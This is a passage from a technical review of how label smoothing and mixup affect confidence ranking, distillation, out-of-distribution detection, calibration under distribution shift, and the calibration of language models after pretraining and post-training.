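
Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it does change the ratio above. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 and logits of 5, 3 and 2 both give a confidence of 0.844. With p = 2 and without subtracting the mean, the ratio is 0.95 for the first set and 0.81 for the second, so the set with the higher top logit ranks lower. Subtracting the mean would make the two sets identical. On ImageNet, subtracting it changes little, because the 1,000 logits already average close to zero and the few highest ones largely determine the ratio.

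Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the one-hot networks in selective classification, without retraining or losing any gain in accuracy. It made little difference to the one-hot networks, whose top logits held no extra information. Normalisation produces a score, not a probability, so anyone who also needs calibrated confidence has to get it separately.

Beck and colleagues were still listing selective classification as a weakness of label smoothing in February 2026.

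There is much less evidence about mixup. Xia and colleagues cite *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) for the finding that mixup can also harm selective classification, and they call for further work. Their gradient argument doesn't apply directly to mixup, which changes the images as well as the labels. Mixup's larger gains in accuracy may also make up for somewhat worse ranking by confidence, at least when the network answers most inputs.

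### Smoothed networks as teachers

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs contain more information than one-hot labels. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, from which the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Probabilities this small barely affect the loss, so distillation often divides the logits by a temperature T. With T = 3, the two probabilities become about 0.01 and 0.001.

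Label smoothing pushes the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which removes some of this information. Müller and colleagues noticed the consequence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing without dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

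The better teacher's student made more mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, but only 17 more. The teachers also differed in dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

In a more systematic experiment on CIFAR-10, they distilled ResNet-56 teachers into an AlexNet student. At every temperature tried, students of the teacher trained on one-hot labels did better than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing. Smoothing made the teachers more accurate, but students of the smoothed teachers did no better than that AlexNet and sometimes did worse.

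Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, got the opposite result. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 teacher with label smoothing raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. The teachers with and without smoothing were almost equally accurate. On a dataset of 200 bird species, students gained 1.3 to 1.4 points, but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate.

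Shen and colleagues accept that smoothing erases information, but argue that most of the loss is between classes that are easy to tell apart. A student network gains little from learning how much a poodle resembles a fish. Smoothing also moves the clusters for toy and miniature poodles further apart, which helps the student with a harder distinction. By their own measure, the erasure was modest, with the variance of the ResNet-50's probabilities within a class falling from 0.322 to 0.311.

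*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the distillation temperature explains the disagreement. The teachers were ResNet-50s, and those trained with label smoothing used ε = 0.1. The table shows the students' accuracy.

| Task and student | One-hot teacher, T = 1 | Smoothed teacher, T = 1 | One-hot teacher, T = 3 | Smoothed teacher, T = 3 |
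|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Bird species, MobileNet-V2 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 79.0% |

At temperature T = 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student every time. At T = 3, its ResNet-18 and MobileNet students were clearly worse, but its ResNet-50 students were no worse. Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain that a higher temperature raises the probabilities of similar classes, so the student places standard poodles closer to miniature poodles and loses the extra separation that smoothing provided.

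Another possible reason is that the student learns from almost uniform targets. If an ImageNet teacher reproduced its smoothed targets exactly, the correct class would be 9,001 times as probable as each of the other 999. At T = 3, that ratio would fall to about 21, and the correct class would get a probability of 0.02.

Temperature doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Müller and colleagues got poor students from smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers even at T = 1. They compared these with one-hot teachers at many temperatures, a stricter test than holding T fixed. But in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' results, the smoothed teacher still produces the better student in four of the five comparisons when each teacher is used at its best temperature. It loses only with MobileNet, by 0.2 points. Smoothing a teacher therefore doesn't generally ruin distillation, but it makes high temperatures risky.

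### Rare classes

Shen and colleagues also found that label smoothing can directly lower accuracy when a few classes have many images and most have few. In ResNets trained on three such datasets, smoothing reduced accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. They conjecture that spreading probability equally over the other classes favours the common ones.

The gain from smoothing also seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. On versions of ImageNet with 100, 500 and 1,000 classes, the average gain was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 points, respectively. These averages cover only two networks.

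### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, even if the image shows something else. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch these images with a score that should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

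Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on STL-10 and used confidence as the score. The unfamiliar inputs were ImageNet photographs of other classes, and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images.

| Method | AUROC, unseen classes | AUROC, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.806 | 0.733 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.959 |
| Ordinary training + temperature scaling | 0.562 | 0.542 |
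| Dropout at test time, averaged over 10 runs | 0.789 | 0.706 |

Mixup did best on both, though most of its advantage was on noise. The figures for temperature scaling are strangely low, since it usually changes the order of predictions very little.

They also moved STL-10 images step by step in random directions until little of the picture remained. The ordinary network's confidence first fell, then rose again far from the training data. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, roughly in line with its accuracy. They caution that these experiments used only one architecture.

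Xiong, Xu and Yao reached the opposite conclusion about mixup in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025). They investigated why torchvision's newer ImageNet models, though more accurate than the originals, are worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The newer training recipe changed many things at once, so they trained ResNet-18s on 200 ImageNet classes and added one change at a time.

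Only label smoothing and mixup did much harm when the score was the highest logit. Mixup on its own lowered AUROC from 0.870 to 0.840 while raising accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9%. Erasing patches, altering colours and shapes, training for longer, and changing the weight decay all had little effect.

Xiong and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Xia and colleagues explain the loss of ranking. Both methods lower the highest logit by a larger percentage on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. If a familiar image's top logit fell from 10 to 7 and an unfamiliar one's fell from 8 to 7.2, the unfamiliar image would now look more familiar.

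Much of the damage is in the last layer. Xiong and colleagues kept the rest of the newer ResNet-50 unchanged and retrained that layer on unmixed images with one-hot labels:

| | Original ResNet-50 | Newer ResNet-50 | Newer, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| AUROC, highest logit | 0.830 | 0.728 | 0.831 |
| AUROC, distance to nearest training images | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
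| AUROC, logits and neighbours combined | 0.867 | 0.658 | 0.775 |

Retraining restored the AUROC of the highest logit but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and a tenth of the training images was enough for a significant improvement. However, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the retrained network still wrongly accepted 63% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 85% for the newer network and 53% for the original.

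### Why the two studies may disagree about mixup

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the score they used. Thulasidasan and colleagues used confidence, which depends only on the differences between logits. Xiong and colleagues' main results use the highest logit, which falls whenever training makes all the logits smaller. When they used distances between the network's internal representations of images, no part of the training recipe changed AUROC by more than 0.01.

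The score probably isn't the only reason. Xia and colleagues used confidence as the score in their experiment with sketches, and label smoothing still did harm, although those images were unfamiliar only in style.

The two studies also used different unfamiliar inputs. Mixup helped most on random noise, which looks unlike any photograph. On unseen classes, it raised AUROC by 0.027 in the first study, about as much as it lowered AUROC in the second. STL-10 also has only a few thousand labelled training images, so mixup had more overfitting to prevent. Testing both scores on the same mixup networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score.

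The way mixup enters the training loss also affects AUROC. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RegMixup, which trains on unmixed images as well as blends, had the same AUROC as training without mixup (0.870) and was 1.2 points more accurate. Their own method adds a loss that keeps the logits of blends below those of unmixed images, and raised AUROC to 0.877.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a separate ability from assigning lower confidence to wrong predictions than to correct ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports that methods designed to improve the first generally made networks worse at the second.

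### Real distribution shift

Under distribution shift, the images still belong to the network's classes, unlike in these tests. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 networks, some from scratch and some from large pretrained models. They compared cross-entropy with focal loss, label smoothing at ε = 0.05, an entropy penalty, and label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty, but did not test mixup.

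Without any rescaling, combining label smoothing with the entropy penalty gave the best results under distribution shift. Among networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone.

After rescaling, no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that people who rescale confidence after training don't need a special loss for calibration.

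Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary images. We would expect this if soft targets mainly lower confidence everywhere, as with the underconfident ImageNet networks in Hekler and colleagues' study.

Rescaling can lower confidence in the same way. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the held-out images used for fitting the temperature. Adding about a tenth as many textures as held-out images worked well. The textures improved calibration under shift whatever the training loss, but sometimes made it substantially worse on ordinary images. Unlike label smoothing, this change is easy to undo by refitting the temperature.

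The texture images often made ensembles' calibration worse, even under shift. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while scaling the average was better on ordinary ones, where Rahaman and Thiery had also found it superior. Without scaling, ensembles trained with both label smoothing and the entropy penalty were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, but on five of them they had a higher ECE on ordinary images.

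## Do the same findings hold for language models?

Many of the findings also hold for language models, but these models are usually fairly well calibrated straight after pretraining, because they learn from far more text than they can memorize. Later training tends to make them overconfident, and label smoothing can then lower their ECE, as it does for overconfident image classifiers. There is little evidence on mixup in language models.

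### A classifier over tokens

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it is a classifier with one class per token. Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, has about 256,000 classes. Pretraining uses cross-entropy loss, and the one-hot target at each step is the token that came next in the text, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples.

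To test a language model on multiple-choice questions, researchers usually label the options A to D and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those four letters as the next token. They take the highest probability as the model's confidence.

A model can also write "I am 90% sure", but that number is part of the generated text and may not match the token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidences were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the reverse for six newer chat models, but they asked the models to state their confidence in every option, including the wrong ones. Label smoothing and mixup act on token probabilities, so the results below are about those probabilities.

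### Better calibration with a worse loss

In Müller and colleagues' translation experiment, label smoothing cut next-token ECE by about two-thirds but raised NLL. They also cite earlier results for the same type of network, in which smoothing improved the BLEU score for translation quality from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity is e to the power of the average NLL, so NLL rose by about 0.05 per token.

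ECE and NLL can move in opposite directions because ECE uses only the probability of the top token, while NLL uses the probability of the token that came next. Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the first does so 65% of the time. A model trained on one-hot targets gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Label smoothing might lower these to 0.63 and 0.27 and spread the other 0.10 over thousands of tokens that never come next. ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but NLL rises from 0.65 to 0.76 because both possible tokens lose a tenth of their probability.

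That loss hardly affects the translation. The translation program uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations, extends each by one token and drops the least probable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smoothing adds only about 0.000003 to each unsuitable token's probability, so these tokens still rank far below the most probable ones.

Müller and colleagues expected better calibration to help beam search, which compares translations by their probabilities. Raising the temperature of the model trained on one-hot labels improved its BLEU score slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed model, so calibration explains only part of label smoothing's gain. They measured ECE with the correct preceding words supplied. When translating, a model continues from its own earlier words, so its confidence in a whole translation could still be wrong.

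### Pretrained models

The first large tests of multiple-choice calibration date from 2022 and 2023. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise describes the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

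*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extended these findings to open-ended questions in 2025, with more than 650 experiments. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters.

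Pretrained models broke this pattern by becoming underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it. Ensembles of image classifiers become underconfident in a similar way.

### One pass or many

When a model trains on text it has never seen, its training loss is also a test loss. In the earlier two-class example, if every training input were new, the network would get 10% of them wrong, and its training loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.90.

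Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this difference with synthetic images of cars and trucks. They trained two vision transformers for 100 epochs, one on the same 10,000 images throughout and the other on new images in every epoch. With new images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout, even early in training, when the network still made many mistakes. With repeated images, it also started below 0.05 but then rose until it was close to the test error rate.

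In both cases, the networks were well calibrated on their training images. Carrell and colleagues found that the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. A model that does about as well on new data as on its training data should therefore be well calibrated. This pattern is empirical, but it fits language models that see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

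Measurements during pretraining fit it too. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tracked the Pythia models and found that next-token ECE dropped early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising. By contrast, ECE rose in the image networks trained for hundreds of epochs.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that pretraining should remove any error in confidence that a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fix. Błasiok and colleagues make a similar argument about classifiers. But pretraining can't remove all mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

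### Overconfident after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. They usually begin with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three tests. The GPT-4 report also found worse calibration after post-training. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found a higher ECE in every post-trained model than in its pretrained version.

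Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found the same change in open models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives their results on MMLU. The chat format presents the question and answer as turns in a conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
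| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised both accuracy and ECE in all six models. On average, ECE rose by 0.131 without the chat format, and using the format raised it by another 0.027.

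The paper describes this as an ECE over all four options, but the numbers look like an ECE for the chosen option only. A model that always put all its probability on one option would have a four-option ECE of half its error rate, which is 0.21 for the smaller Gemma, but the table gives 0.42. If the figures do cover only the chosen option, both Gemma models have an ECE about as high as their error rate, which means they were almost certain of nearly every answer.

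*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence even without memorization, because a reward is usually not a proper scoring rule. If answer A is right 70% of the time and only right answers are rewarded, a model gets the most reward by always picking A. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks have a similar flaw. They score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing can only help.

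*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared versions of Mistral-7B taken after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last version was less well calibrated than the other two, and direct preference optimization was the only stage that did not train with cross-entropy.

Supervised fine-tuning can still cause overconfidence because it often repeats a small dataset, as image training does. Xie and colleagues saw this overconfidence when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B. Developers may have good reason to repeat the data, though. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for many epochs on a small set of long worked solutions gave better results than a single pass over a larger set, even though the model grew more confident in predictions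 that diverged from the validation data.

### Label smoothing in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has a one-hot target for every token, so label smoothing is easy to add. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained language models, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Temperature scaling improved calibration on data like the training data, while label smoothing improved it on data from other sources. This resembles the results for image classifiers under distribution shift.

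The main study of larger models is *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025). It fine-tuned three pretrained models on three instruction datasets, both with one-hot targets and with label smoothing (ε = 0.1). The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
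| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu3Mixture | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
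| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. ECE also fell on two other multiple-choice tests.

These results are more consistent than those for image classifiers, where the same ε often caused underconfidence. One reason may be that smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, while the test compares only four letters. Suppose the true probabilities of A to D are 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With unlimited data, smoothing would lower them to 0.72, 0.09, 0.054 and 0.036. If the test rescales the four to add up to 1, it recovers the original probabilities and the bias disappears.

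The comparison lacks a baseline with temperature scaling, which did as well as or better than label smoothing in most image experiments. Kadavath and colleagues' success with a single temperature suggests that rescaling might work here too. The results therefore show that label smoothing is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than temperature scaling, which takes less compute.

### Why a large vocabulary can weaken the effect

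The same study found that smoothing lowered calibration error less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter LLaMA3 models than in the 8-billion-parameter one. It attributes this to the smaller models' combination of a large vocabulary and a small hidden size, D, the length of the list of numbers that the output layer turns into logits.

If we limit the size of each of those numbers and of the output layer's weights, the whole list of logits can have a length of at most R, which grows with the square root of D. The most confident output within this limit has one high logit and K − 1 equal lower ones, with a gap of almost exactly R. Its confidence is about

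1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−R))

With R = 12, the highest possible confidence is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 but only 0.39 for one of 256,000, because many more tokens share the remaining probability. Doubling the hidden size raises R to about 17 and the larger vocabulary's limit to 0.99. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident, so smoothing would have little to correct. The model limited to 0.39 could not reach the smoothed target of 0.90, which requires a logit gap of 14.7.

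The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The original Gemma-2B, which has a very large vocabulary and a hidden size of 2,048, changed less under smoothing than LLaMA3.2-1B. But Gemma2-2B, with a similar vocabulary and hidden size, was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to softcapping, a function in Gemma2 that keeps logits within a fixed range. This is hard to follow, since a cap on the logits should make extreme confidence harder to reach. The formula also gives only an upper limit for a fixed R, and training can raise R by enlarging the weights.

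Large vocabularies also make smoothing use more memory. One-hot cross-entropy depends only on the correct token's logit and the softmax total, which efficient programs compute without storing every logit. Smoothing also requires the sum of all the logits, and many of those programs don't support this. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a standard smoothed loss used 28,000 MB. The study's own program avoids most of this by adding up the logits in blocks, and used 1,164 MB.

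### Mixup on text

Mixup is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be averaged. Researchers therefore mix either the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) or the hidden states that later layers compute from them. For example, to train a sentence classifier, we could run two sentences through the model, average their final hidden states with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and train the output layer to predict their labels mixed in the same proportion.

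Mixing embeddings position by position blends unrelated words and requires padding when sentences differ in length. Mixing hidden states avoids this, but the earlier layers process only unmixed sentences, so mixup constrains them less directly. Mixup is even harder to apply to text generation, because each position would need a target that mixes two unrelated continuations.

There is little evidence on whether mixup improves calibration in language models. Thulasidasan and colleagues improved calibration on three text datasets, but they used a small convolutional network rather than a large pretrained model. The 2026 study *inversedMixup* used a language model to turn blended text back into sentences, but the judgements of 100 such sentences were about whether their labels still fitted, not whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. We cannot tell from either result whether mixup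 would correct the overconfidence that post-training causes, or how it would compare with adjusting a single temperature.
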